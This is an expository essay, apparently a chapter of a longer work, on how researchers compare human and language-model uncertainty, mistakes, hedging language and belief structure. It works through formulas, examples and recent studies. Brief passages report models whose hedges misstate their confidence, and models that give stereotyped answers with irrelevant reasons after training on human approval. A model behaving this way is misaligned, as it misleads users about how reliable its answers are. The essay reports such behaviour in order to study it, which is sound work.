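Here *p*_i is the share of answers that option *i* receives. Entropy is 0 if all the answers are the same and log₂ *N* if they split evenly over *N* options. Dividing by log₂ *N* gives normalised entropy, the version used for SimBench. On the Philadelphia question:

People, 60% yes: −0.6 log₂ 0.6 − 0.4 log₂ 0.4 ≈ 0.97

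Model B, 98% yes: −0.98 log₂ 0.98 − 0.02 log₂ 0.02 ≈ 0.14

Model C, which says yes 2% of the time, also has an entropy of 0.14, because entropy ignores which answer is the popular one.

Uncertainty alignment is usually a rank correlation. A researcher ranks the questions from least to most uncertain for people, ranks them again for the model, and calculates

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ *d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *n* is the number of questions and *d* is the difference between a question's two ranks (the formula assumes no ties). The result is 1 if the two orders are the same, around 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Since only the order counts, a researcher can compare people's hesitation in seconds with a model's entropy.

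A model can do very well on uncertainty alignment and very badly on calibration, or the reverse. Suppose two more imaginary models, D and E, answer 100 questions on each of three subjects.

| Subject | Normalised entropy of people's answers | Model D: confidence and share correct | Model E: confidence and share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 0.2 | 60%, 60% | 95%, 75% |
| Rivers | 0.5 | 75%, 75% | 85%, 65% |
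| Treaties | 0.8 | 90%, 90% | 75%, 55% |

Model D is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is lowest on capitals, which people find easiest, and highest on treaties. Its rank correlation with people is −1. Model E has a rank correlation of 1, although its confidence is 20 points too high on every subject. A user who trusted its 95% confidence would be wrong far more often than they expected.

### Thirty small models

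*Investigating Human-Aligned Large Language Model Uncertainty* (Moore, Watson and colleagues, 2025) reports what it describes as the first direct comparison of human and model uncertainty. It used 38 Pew survey questions with no correct answer, so that gaps in a model's knowledge couldn't explain its uncertainty. *Human-Alignment and Calibration of Inference-Time Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Moore, Roberts and Watson, 2025) repeated the comparison with 2,998 survey questions and ten models. The best measures of model uncertainty had a correlation of at least 0.5 with human disagreement in every model. But the models chose people's most popular answer only 27% to 43% of the time, compared with about 26.5% for random guessing, and their rankings of the options matched people's no better than chance.

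So a model might share people's doubts without sharing their opinions. But part of the correlation may arise because the questions had different numbers of options, and the paper's entropy formula doesn't divide by the maximum possible for each question. A model that always split its answers evenly would have an entropy of 1 on a two-option question and 2 on a four-option one. People's answers also tend to spread out when there are more options, so even this model would seem to share their doubts.

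Moore and colleagues (2026) used normalised entropy, which removes most of this problem. They tested 15 base models with 1 to 13 billion parameters and the instruction-tuned version of each, all from the Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Falcon families. The table compares the models' uncertainty with people's.

| Question set | Human data | Correlation with model uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoQA: 8,724 preference questions in the style of the game show *Family Feud* | Shares of answers, from about 89 people per question | Consistent but very weak |
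| CamChoice: 504 reading comprehension questions | Shares of answers | Present in some models and measures |
| Coane: 421 general knowledge questions, multiple choice | Shares of answers from older adults | Weak to moderate |
| The same multiple-choice questions | Response times | Present in some models and measures |
| The same questions, open-ended | Response times | Almost none |

They calculated a model's uncertainty in many ways, all from the probabilities it gave to possible next tokens. The simplest measure was 1 minus the highest probability. Others were the entropy over the whole vocabulary, over the 5 to 100 most likely tokens, and over the answer letters alone. Another was the number of tokens needed to reach a total probability such as 90%. For open-ended answers, they averaged these measures over the words the model wrote, and also tried using only the first word.

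The lack of correlation on open-ended questions matters most in practice, because people usually ask chatbots questions of this kind. Wording may partly explain the lack of correlation. A model that is certain of an answer but could phrase it in several ways spreads its probability over several tokens, so it looks unsure.

Larger models were no closer to people than smaller ones. On the Coane multiple-choice questions, instruction tuning reduced uncertainty alignment on nearly every measure and worsened calibration on many. This fits the SimBench finding that tuning concentrates a model's answers on one option.

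On those questions, every model had a calibration error of about 10 points or less on at least one measure, while people's error was 21 to 23 points. This doesn't show that the models knew their limits better than people did. Moore and colleagues inferred people's confidence from disagreement or response time instead of asking for it. They also calculated people's error question by question, whereas models' answers were sorted into bins, which lets errors in opposite directions cancel. Each model was also scored on many measures, which made a low error on at least one of them more likely.

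The strongest signs of human-like doubt came from the models' internal activations. The researchers trained probes on these activations to predict people's doubt about each multiple-choice Coane question. In Gemma 2 9B, the best probe's estimates had a correlation of about 0.6 with the entropy of people's answers, while measures based on output probabilities reached at most 0.32. But these are different kinds of correlation, and the probe had an advantage because it was trained on human data, whereas the output measures involved no training.

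Like the probes for truth, these may be picking up something else. If the internal activity shows that a question is about an obscure treaty, a probe can predict that people will disagree from the topic alone. A better test would be to change the activity the probe relies on and see whether the model becomes more or less sure of its answers.

These models are small and several generations old, and nearly all the questions were short. On a different task, labelling the emotions in texts, two newer commercial models were not clearly better than an older model. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) reports rank correlations with human disagreement of 0.23 for GPT-5.4-mini, 0.20 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.22 for the older Llama 3.1 8B. RoBERTa, a much smaller language model trained further on human emotion labels, reached 0.47. I would not assume that the largest current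 models behave like any of these.

Riedler and colleagues also found only a weak correlation between their annotators' disagreement and the uncertainty of 13 models that process both images and text. Some of that weakness comes from the human data. If the public would split 80 to 20 between two labels, five annotators will agree unanimously about a third of the time, and the item will look easy when it isn't. Even the uncertainty of a model with exactly the public's doubts would therefore have a correlation well below 1 with the annotators' disagreement.

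### Doubt about images

Research on image recognition uses a stricter metric, which also checks which labels people and the model are torn between. Cross-entropy is

CE(*P*, *Q*) = −Σ_i *P*_i ln *Q*_i

where *P*_i is the share of people who choose label *i* and *Q*_i is the model's probability for it. It equals the KL divergence from people to the model plus the entropy of people's labels (using natural logarithms for both). The best possible score is therefore the human entropy and not 0. If 60% of people think a blurry photograph shows a cat and 40% a dog, a model with the same percentages scores 0.67. A model that gives 98% to "cat" and 2% to "dog" scores 1.58, even though its top answer is also the most popular one.

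In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019), Peterson, Battleday and colleagues collected the data that made this comparison practical. They had 2,571 people sort tiny photographs into ten categories, such as cat, dog and truck, and obtained 511,400 judgements of 10,000 images, about 51 for each.

Ordinary training, with one correct label per photograph, produced networks with little human-like doubt. For one network, VGG, the cross-entropy with people's labels was 0.71, where lower means a closer match. More training on single labels lowered it to 0.54, and training on the spread of human labels for each photograph lowered it to 0.34. When Peterson and colleagues instead gave every photograph in a category the same average spread, the cross-entropy was 0.42. Knowing which photographs confuse people therefore helps more than knowing only that people sometimes mistake cats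 for dogs. Networks trained on human labels were also less confident when they were wrong, and slightly more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of image (51.4% compared with 49.4% on the hardest set).

A network can also become more human-like without training on data about how people disagree. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) trained 11 versions of one network with different weights on two goals, naming the category and learning what images generally look like. The cross-entropy with people's labels was lowest when learning what images look like had a weight of 0.8. Their explanation is that a network trained only to name categories is too confident about ambiguous images, while one trained only on the images' appearance has a poor grasp of the categories. The best weight ranged from 0.3 to 0.8 across their six tests of human-likeness,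 so the network that best matches people's doubts may not best match them in other ways.

Chang Ortega and colleagues compare these scores with a human ceiling of 0.55, the cross-entropy between the labels of separate groups of people. This comparison is useful, but a model can score better, as VGG did with 0.34 on the same dataset. The labels from a small group of people are probably a poor forecast of another group's labels. If nobody in a group of 25 says "dog", the forecast gives "dog" almost no chance and is penalized heavily when someone in the other group says it. A model can avoid this penalty by giving a little probability to every plausible label.

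### Getting the same items wrong

Comparing mistakes requires less data than comparing doubts, because one answer per item from each person or model is enough. Robert Geirhos and colleagues introduced the most common metric, error consistency, in 2020:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of items on which two systems are both right or both wrong. Expected agreement is the share we would see if their mistakes were independent. If the systems have accuracies *p*_A and *p*_B, expected agreement is *p*_A*p*_B + (1 − *p*_A)(1 − *p*_B).

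Suppose a person and a model each get 80 of 100 items right, and they are both right or both wrong on 80 items. If their mistakes were independent, their expected agreement would be 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so κ is (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.375. They are both wrong on 10 items, which is half of each one's mistakes. With independent mistakes, the expected number would be 4.

People don't score close to 1 with each other either. Chang Ortega and colleagues cite a human ceiling of about 0.39 for distorted photographs.

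The metric also penalises a model for being more accurate than people. If a model is right on 95% of items and a person on 80%, the highest possible κ is about 0.35, and they reach it only if the person gets wrong every item the model gets wrong. As models overtake people on a test, error consistency can therefore fall even if people also make all the mistakes the models still make. Researchers should report the highest κ that the two accuracies allow, or choose items on which people and the model are about equally accurate.

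### Choosing the same wrong answer

Error consistency counts two systems as agreeing when both misclassify the same photograph, even if one calls a bear a cat and the other calls it a book. *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* (Xu, Bikakis and colleagues, 2025) proposes two metrics that take into account which wrong answers the systems give.

Misclassification agreement uses the same κ formula, but only for items that both systems get wrong. Observed agreement is the share of these items on which both give the same wrong answer. Expected agreement is calculated from how often each system uses each label. Suppose the person and the model above give the same wrong answer on 7 of their 10 shared mistakes, and each spreads its wrong answers evenly over five labels. Expected agreement is then 0.2, and the score is (0.7 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2) = 0.625.

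This metric works well only when there are many possible labels. On a yes-or-no question, two systems that are both wrong must have given the same answer, so their agreement isn't evidence that they make similar mistakes. On four-option questions, two systems that choose at random among the wrong options would score about 0.11 instead of 0, because the expected agreement doesn't account for both having ruled out the correct option. With the 16 categories common in image tests, the same bias is under 0.01. Anyone who applies the metric to survey-style questions about facts needs to correct for it.

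The other metric, class-level error similarity, doesn't require the two systems to see the same items. For each true category, such as bear, Xu and colleagues calculate the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two systems' distributions of wrong answers. They add up the divergences, giving more weight to categories with more mistakes, and convert the total *D* into a similarity of 1/(1 + *D*). Researchers can therefore compare a new model with an old experiment for which only a table of people's confusions survives. However, the metric can't show whether both systems confuse the *same* bears with cats.

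Xu and colleagues tested whether similar mistakes reflect similar internal processing. They correlated their error metrics with representational measures, which compare two systems' internal activity. One of these, centered kernel alignment, measures whether images that produce similar activity in one network also do so in the other. The correlations were generally strong within a single dataset but weaker when the researchers pooled datasets.

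But this test compared only models with other models, because the researchers had no recordings of human brain activity. The result therefore doesn't establish that a model with human-like mistakes processes images as people do. Where the researchers did have human answers, pairs of models tended to make the most similar mistakes, followed by pairs of people, and then pairs of one model and one person.

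The difficulty of the items can affect which model's mistakes look most human. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) sorted distorted photographs by how much the distortion reduced people's accuracy. They then divided each model's similarity to people by people's similarity to each other. Under moderate distortion, convolutional networks, an older design that builds up an image from small patches, made mistakes more like people's than vision transformers did, which relate distant parts of an image to each other, but under severe distortion the order reversed. Models trained on both images and text did well in both conditions, but no model came close to matching people as well as people match each other.

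The vision transformers were the least human-like under moderate distortion even though they were often more accurate than the other models, so accuracy is a poor guide to whether a model makes human-like mistakes. The researchers left out the most extreme distortions, where people were only guessing. Any mistakes that people and models shared on those images would be coincidences, so including them in an average would reveal little about either.

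All of this evidence comes from image recognition, mostly with older models. For language, *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that people and language models made some similar mistakes on everyday problems about cause and effect after a one-word change altered the correct answer. The mistakes were also very consistent from one language model to another.

### Whether shared mistakes are desirable

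A model's human-like mistakes may be in places people already check, though people may not expect a model to fail where they would. When people and the model make different mistakes, each can catch the other's. The table shows how much this could help when a person and a model each get 80 of 100 items right.

| | Both wrong | Only one wrong | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half their mistakes are the same | 10 | 20 | 0.375 |
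| Their mistakes are independent | 4 | 32 | 0 |
| They share no mistakes | 0 | 40 | −0.25 |

If someone looks into every disagreement and always finds the right answer, the number of errors falls from 20 to 10, 4 or 0. But resolving 40 disagreements takes twice as long as resolving 20. With more than two options, the person and the model may both be wrong but give different answers, so checking disagreements also reveals some shared failures. In that case, low misclassification agreement is an advantage too.

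Results from pairs of models suggest that comparing answers exposes more errors when the two sides make different mistakes. In *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026), a second run of the same model repeated 64% to 83% of the first run's errors in tasks that involved clicking on an image. Comparing two runs of GPT-6.1 exposed only 4 of its 23 errors, while comparing it with a different model exposed 14. The numbers are small and the comparison included no people, but a person whose mistakes closely resembled the model's would presumably be as poor a check as the second run.

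The better goal depends largely on whether users have an answer of their own. A radiologist who reads a scan before seeing the model's reading will notice when they disagree, so it helps if the model's mistakes are different from the radiologist's. Someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar drug has nothing to compare its answer with and has to guess when to check it.

Human-like mistakes seem to help this second person, but they are also the mistakes people are least likely to notice. Someone who believes that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania won't check a model that gives the same answer. Chang Ortega and colleagues also warn that a more human-like model can reproduce people's errors, biases and overconfidence. For a user with no independent answer, I think it matters more that the model's confidence is low when it is likely to be wrong, whether or not people would be unsure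 too.

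## Comparing what a model knows with what people think it knows

A user who can't check a model's answer has to judge from its wording how likely it is to be right. That judgement is a belief about the model, and researchers can compare it with the model's own confidence and its accuracy without surveying people's beliefs about the subject of the question.

### The calibration gap and the discrimination gap

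*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, January 2025) compared model confidence with human confidence. Model confidence is the probability the model gives to its own answer. Human confidence is a reader's estimate of the chance that the answer is right, based only on the model's explanation.

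They scored the model's confidence and people's confidence in its answers by calibration error and by the area under the curve (AUC). AUC is how often a right answer gets more confidence than a wrong one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The calibration gap is people's calibration error minus the model's, and the discrimination gap is the model's AUC minus people's.

Suppose a model answers 200 questions. It has a confidence of 0.9 in 100 answers, of which 90 are right, and 0.5 in the other 100, of which 50 are right. Its calibration error is 0 and its AUC is about 0.74, counting ties as half. If every explanation sounds equally sure, a reader might give every answer 0.9. Only 70% of the answers are right, so the reader's calibration error is 20 points and their AUC is 0.5. Telling the reader that the model is right 70% of the time would close the calibration gap but not the discrimination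 gap, because the reader still couldn't tell which answers were more likely to be wrong. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) makes the same point about models. A model that is right 60% of the time and always reports 0.6 is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone spot its errors.

In the first experiment, 122 people in the United States each rated 40 answers with the explanations the models wrote by default.

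| Model and questions | Share of answers right | Model's AUC | People's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, 350 multiple-choice exam questions | 55% | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, 350 multiple-choice exam questions | 50% | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini, 336 trivia questions | 63% | 0.781 | 0.592 |

People did only slightly better than guessing. Their calibration error was much larger than the models', and on the exam questions this was mainly because they trusted the answers too much. For GPT-3.5, their calibration error was about 29 points, whether or not they thought they knew the subject.

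Another 179 people saw explanations of three lengths that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Their confidence rose with each step from "not sure" to "sure". It also rose with length, although longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC for telling them apart was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a bare statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]".

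Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings where the wording matched the model's confidence, such as "I am not sure" on an answer with low confidence. Both gaps narrowed for all three models, though people generally remained worse calibrated than the models. Because this was a simulation from existing ratings, nobody used a model whose wording always matched its confidence. People who did might learn to pay more attention to the wording.

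Recognising doubtful answers didn't help people give better ones. On the exam questions, participants kept the model's answer 82% of the time. When they changed it, their new answer was right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model's original answers to those questions. A warning helps mainly when the user can look the answer up or ask someone who knows.

The size of the gaps depends partly on the study's design. Steyvers and colleagues chose similar numbers of questions at each level of model confidence, so doubtful answers were more common than in ordinary use. A person who trusted the model the right amount for ordinary questions would therefore have looked overconfident. The AUC formula printed in their paper also counts a tie between the ratings of a right and a wrong answer as zero, whereas the usual formula counts it as half. If they calculated AUC as printed, people who often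 gave the same round number would look worse at telling right answers from wrong ones than they are.

A more serious problem for a metric of epistemic alignment is that the calibration gap compares the model's and the reader's calibration errors rather than their beliefs. If 70% of answers are right and confidence is always 0.6 for the model and 0.8 for the reader, both have a calibration error of 10 points. The gap is therefore 0, even though their confidence differs by 20 points on every question. Researchers should also report the average absolute difference between the reader's and the model's confidence on each question.

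### Later studies of trust in answers

All three models are now several generations old. Later experiments have studied similar questions with newer models but haven't repeated the full comparison. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave 125 high school graduates DeepSeek R1's answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong.

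| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| An argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided arguments really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, and that the model's reasoning was persuasive without being informative. Their figures don't support the second claim. People who saw the full reasoning accepted far more right answers, and no more wrong ones, than people who saw no explanation. The gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers was 21 points both with full reasoning and with two-sided arguments. Each figure rests on only about 100 judgements, so the seven-point drop in wrong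 answers accepted with two-sided arguments could be chance.

Displaying uncertainty may also do less than stating it in a sentence. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared a baseline with three displays, which attached uncertainty to single tokens, to relations or to the whole output. People's average confidence in the model's answers ranged from 3.44 to 3.62 on a five-point scale and did not differ significantly between conditions. In all four conditions, people were more confident when the model was right than when it was wrong.

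These results suggest that people still accept many wrong answers. The results don't show how large either gap is for current models. Measuring the gaps would require recording how confident the model and the reader each are in the same answers.

### How people generalise from one answer

People also form beliefs about whether a model will correctly answer questions they haven't asked it. Someone who sees a model solve a physics problem may expect it to do simple arithmetic. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this pattern of inference the human generalisation function. They write it as *b*(*x* | *x*′, *f*), a person's credence, after seeing model *f*'s response to question *x*′, that *f* will answer question *x* correctly.

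To measure it, the researchers asked people how likely an unnamed model was to answer one question correctly, showed them a response to another question, and let them revise their estimate. People kept their original estimate for most random pairs of questions, so the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would change people's estimates, and used more of those pairs. They collected 18,972 examples from 79 tasks.

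People's inferences were fairly predictable. BERT distinguished pairs that changed beliefs from pairs that didn't with an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.60 for a rule based only on whether the first answer was right. BERT predicted a change 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. For example, a wrong answer to an easy question about colour would be more likely to change expectations about chemistry than a right answer, which would do little to raise them.

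Such inferences work well for people, because someone who can do hard problems can usually do easier ones of the same kind. Models don't always follow this pattern. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, a 2025 laboratory experiment, cites research by Dreyfuss and Raux in which people wrongly assumed that tasks that are hard for humans are also hard for a language model.

A more capable model can therefore do worse on the questions people give it. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two models, and the table adds numbers to their example. Suppose there are 100 questions each on arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable calculus. Model F can answer only the arithmetic questions. Model G can also answer the multivariable calculus questions, but not the single-variable ones, which people would expect to be easier.

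| | Model F | Model G |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers on all 300 questions | 100 | 200 |
| What the user gives it after a short trial | Arithmetic | All three subjects |
| Share right among the questions given | 100% | 67% |

Model G can correctly answer every question Model F can, and more, but its user gets 100 wrong answers while Model F's user gets none. If a right answer gains 1 point and a wrong one loses *c* points, Model F scores 100 and Model G scores 200 − 100*c*. Model F is therefore the better choice when a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good (*c* > 1).

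Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight real models, with a score that gives mistakes a weight α:

score = Σ [*yb* + α(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*)] / Σ [*y* + α(1 − *y*)]

Here *y* is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and *b* is the person's credence that it will be right. A weight of 1 suits someone who would use the model whenever *b* is above 50%, and a weight of 99 suits someone who would use it only when *b* is above 99%. With a weight of 1, GPT-4 scored highest (0.569) and Alpaca 7B, a much smaller model, lowest (0.466), but with a weight of 99, Alpaca scored highest (0.392) and GPT-4 lowest (0.379). Vafa and colleagues explain that a capable model's successes make people too confident about the questions it will get wrong.

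The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. With a weight of 99, right answers hardly count, so the score is close to people's average doubt about the questions the model gets wrong. The two scores therefore imply that people's average credence on those questions was about 0.62 for GPT-4 and 0.61 for Alpaca. A one-point difference could easily be chance with 500 sampled pairs of questions. The credences were also BERT's estimates of what people would believe, and nobody in the study chose which questions to give a model.

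More recent work supports the broader idea that people misjudge where a model will succeed. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. After they read its explanations, their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found that users carried their beliefs about a model from one task to another, as if they had a single overall impression of it. Carrying beliefs over in this way would lead to the mistake Model G's user makes.

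### Where "probably" loses its meaning

A reader can have too much or too little confidence in a model's answer because the model chose a misleading word or because the reader misunderstood a reasonable one. *Epistemic misalignment in human-AI systems* (Kejriwal, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, offers a taxonomy that helps to separate these failures.

| | Internal uncertainty | Communicated uncertainty |
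|---|---|---|
| Person | A credence | Hedges such as "probably" |
| Model | Risk of error, learned by reducing errors on training data | Language shaped by training on human preferences |

Kejriwal argues that when a model hedges, people assume, as they would with a person, that the hedge reports a degree of confidence based on an understanding of causes. But developers train models to write responses that people prefer, so a model may write "probably" because raters liked cautious language.

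A model's words can misrepresent its internal confidence. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) lists the average probability associated with each phrase when GPT-4o answered science questions. The average was 0.710 for "I think" but only 0.355 for "very likely", which usually expresses more confidence. It was 0 for "likely", an extreme figure that may reflect very few answers. Confidence stated as a number can mislead too. According to *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), models' stated confidence nearly always predicted whether they would decline to answer better than it predicted whether they were right. A measure based on token probabilities predicted both about equally well.

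Readers can also misjudge a model's confidence if they interpret words like "unlikely" differently than the model does, but models and people mostly agree on what such words mean. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) asked models what numbers they attach to these words and compared the results with a summary of 20 studies of people. Most models put the words in the same order as people did, though a few converted between words and numbers no better than chance. Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 matched people on some English expressions but not others, and diverged further in Chinese contexts. Even a model that defines "very likely" much as people do may use it for answers that are probably wrong.

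The two failures need different remedies. If a model writes "probably" only when its confidence is about 0.7, but readers take the word to mean 0.9, a short guide to the model's vocabulary could fix the problem. If the model writes "probably" for everything from 0.4 to 0.95, its wording has to change, because the word no longer separates good answers from bad ones and a guide can't restore that distinction.

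The taxonomy lists where uncertainty is held or expressed, but gives no way to measure how much the uncertainty differs from one place to another. Kejriwal's claim that people and machines represent and communicate uncertainty in "fundamentally incompatible ways" also seems too strong. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, the models' probabilities carried information about which answers were right, and readers were better at judging answers when the wording followed those probabilities.

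### Scoring wording against support

Some researchers try to score a model's wording without asking readers. *The Polite Liar* proposes a confidence–evidence ratio:

Φ = E[confidence] / E[evidence support]

The numerator is how assertive the wording is, based on its hedges and qualifiers. The denominator is how well evidence supports the claim, based, for example, on how closely the claim matches text retrieved from trusted sources. E stands for the expected value, or average. A ratio near 1 means the wording suits the evidence, a much higher ratio means it overstates the evidence, and a much lower ratio means it is needlessly cautious.

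Calibration alone can't detect the problem this ratio addresses. In one of the paper's examples, a model has 70% confidence in each of 50 trivia answers and gets 35 right, so it is perfectly calibrated. But it writes "The answer is X" every time, and its users never learn that 15 of the answers are wrong.

The paper calls the ratio "regulative, not immediately deployable", meaning that it describes what a training signal should track. The paper gives no rule for turning "probably" into a number, or for putting that number on the same scale as a match with retrieved text, so a ratio of 1 has no fixed meaning yet. Averaging can also hide errors. Suppose a model scores 0.9 for assertiveness and 0.3 for evidence on one answer, and 0.3 and 0.9 on another. It overclaims once and underclaims once, but both averages are 0.6, so the ratio is a perfect 1. Comparing the two scores for each answer separately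 would avoid this.

Bakhshi (2026), in *Saying More Than They Know*, counts features of the text instead. "Genuine" markers tie a claim to evidence or limit its force, as "may" and "some studies suggest" do. "Performed" hesitancy sounds uncertain without doing either, such as a passing remark that an issue is complex. The main score, form–meaning divergence, is

δ = ρ × ε_p / (ε_g + 1)

where ρ, ε_p and ε_g are the numbers of rhetorical devices, performed markers and genuine markers per sentence.

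Bakhshi applied it to 225 argumentative texts, a third written by experts, a third by other human authors and a third by four language models. The models used 0.114 performed markers per sentence, about twice as many as the experts (0.057) or the other authors (0.058). Their average divergence was 0.017, compared with 0.009 for the experts and 0.012 for the other authors. The models also used groups of three parallel phrases nearly twice as often as the experts did.

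This result doesn't show whether the models sounded more or less sure than they were, because Bakhshi didn't measure their confidence or whether their claims were true. The prompts told the models to engage honestly with uncertainty, but the human writers had no such instruction. Bakhshi thinks the instruction reduced the models' performed hesitancy, but it could equally have increased it. A language model can do the labelling, as it did here, but Bakhshi didn't formally check its labels against human coders' labels.

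The formulas also need work. Bakhshi adds 1 to the rate of genuine markers, which is small, so genuine markers barely affect the divergence. Raising the rate from the other authors' level (0.182 per sentence) to the experts' (0.283) lowers the divergence by only about 8%. A second score, ε_g / (ε_p + 1), is supposed to exceed 1 when genuine markers outnumber performed ones, but the experts scored 0.267 despite using about five times as many genuine markers as performed ones.

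Yona and colleagues suggest a standard that is easier to test, called faithful uncertainty. A model should say it is confident when it would probably give the same answer if asked again, and say it is uncertain when it might well give a different one. Researchers can check this by repeating the question, without having to decide what counts as evidence. But a model would also pass this test if it gave the same wrong answer every time and said it was confident.

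Wording that faithfully reflects a model's confidence can also be no more informative than that confidence. Yona and colleagues report that models' AUC on realistic factual questions is usually between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUC of 0.71 and a 25% error rate, and found that reducing its error rate to 5% required withholding 52% of its right answers. A reader who had only the model's hedges to decide which answers to reject would face the same trade-off.

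All these scores also require turning words into numbers. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) maps hedged language to confidence scores, then checks those scores for calibration and discrimination. A good general mapping may still not fit a particular audience, since a doctor and a patient can interpret "unlikely" differently. It is slower to ask a sample of the intended readers how likely each answer is to be right, but this measures the belief the wording produces, including effects of length and tone that a count of hedges would miss.

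## Comparing how beliefs hang together and change

The metrics described so far score answers one question at a time. Two believers can give the same answers but understand the world differently, and the difference may appear only when they are asked other questions or given new evidence.

### Equal answers, different pictures

*Dimensions of Disagreement* (Oktar, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) separates two kinds of disagreement. Divergence is a distance between judgements, such as the gap between two people's credences in the same claim. Representational misalignment is a difference in how two minds or systems organise a subject, including what they think causes what and which things they treat as alike.

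The main example is the dispute between Galileo and Pope Urban VIII over whether the Sun or the Earth is at the centre of the universe. Early Sun-centred and Earth-centred models predicted much the same positions for the planets. If someone had asked both men how likely an eclipse was on each of a hundred dates, their credences would have been nearly identical. A metric based on those questions would have shown close agreement despite their dispute about the layout of the universe.

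Asking more questions doesn't necessarily expose such a difference. Earth-centred and Sun-centred astronomers both expected stars to look the same size all year, the former because they thought the stars were always equally far away, and the latter because they thought the stars were too distant for the Earth's movement to matter. The cycle of Venus did distinguish the two theories. A metric therefore needs some questions on which different pictures lead to different answers. Oktar and colleagues point to statistical methods that search for such questions, but researchers have used them only in simple domains such as judging faces.

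People can also share the beliefs a researcher measures and still disagree. Two people may both believe that vaccines come from scientific research, but only one supports compulsory vaccination, because only one trusts scientists. A survey about where vaccines come from would miss this difference.

Training models on human ratings may create hidden differences, because it rewards answers that people approve of, regardless of how the model produces them. Oktar and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which models read ambiguous crime stories with two suspects. Models trained to denounce racism and sexism still consistently picked the suspect from the stereotyped group and cited irrelevant details as their reasons.

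### Comparing similarity judgements

Representational similarity analysis compares how people and a model relate the same concepts to each other, without translating one representation into the other. People rate how alike each pair of concepts is, and the researcher puts the average ratings in a matrix with one row and one column per concept. A second matrix contains the model's ratings of the same pairs, or similarities calculated from its internal activity. Each matrix contains every pair twice, so the researcher keeps only the numbers above the diagonal, then calculates the correlation, usually a rank correlation, between the two lists.

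Suppose a person and two imaginary language models rate three concepts from 0 (nothing alike) to 1 (identical).

| Pair | Person | Model H | Model J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth and Mars | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Earth and Sun | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Mars and Sun | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Rank correlation with the person | | 1 | −1 |

The person and Model H group the Earth with Mars, as two planets. Model J groups Mars with the Sun, as two bodies that circle the Earth. All three could still predict the same eclipses.

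With three concepts, the correlation can take only four values, so real studies need many more concepts. But 100 concepts make 4,950 pairs, and *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) notes that early research could cover few concepts for this reason. Calculating similarities from ordinary ratings takes less work. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) uses ratings of 766 words on ten dimensions of meaning and compares the dimensions with each other, which makes only 45 pairs.

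The analysis keeps only relative distances and discards how large they are overall, so Model H gets a perfect score even though it treats every pair as less alike than the person does. This can be harmless. If your red looks like my green, we can still communicate as long as we both find red closer to purple than to green.

Similarity analysis based on the gaps between credences can give a perfect score even when a person and a model disagree about every claim. Suppose the person has credences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 in three claims, and the model has credences of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. The gaps between the three pairs of claims are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.7 for both of them. Researchers should therefore compare the answers themselves as well. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) does both for ratings of sentences, with a comparison between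 two random groups of people as the baseline.

### Which opinions go together

Surveys offer another way to compare structure, because they show which opinions people tend to hold together. Suppose that 50 of 100 people want religion to have a bigger role in society, 50 think mothers of young children should stay at home, and 33 hold both opinions. The correlation between the two answers is 0.32. If a model's answers are yes to both questions in 50 conversations and no to both in another 50, its share of yes answers to each question is the same as people's, but the correlation between its answers is 1.

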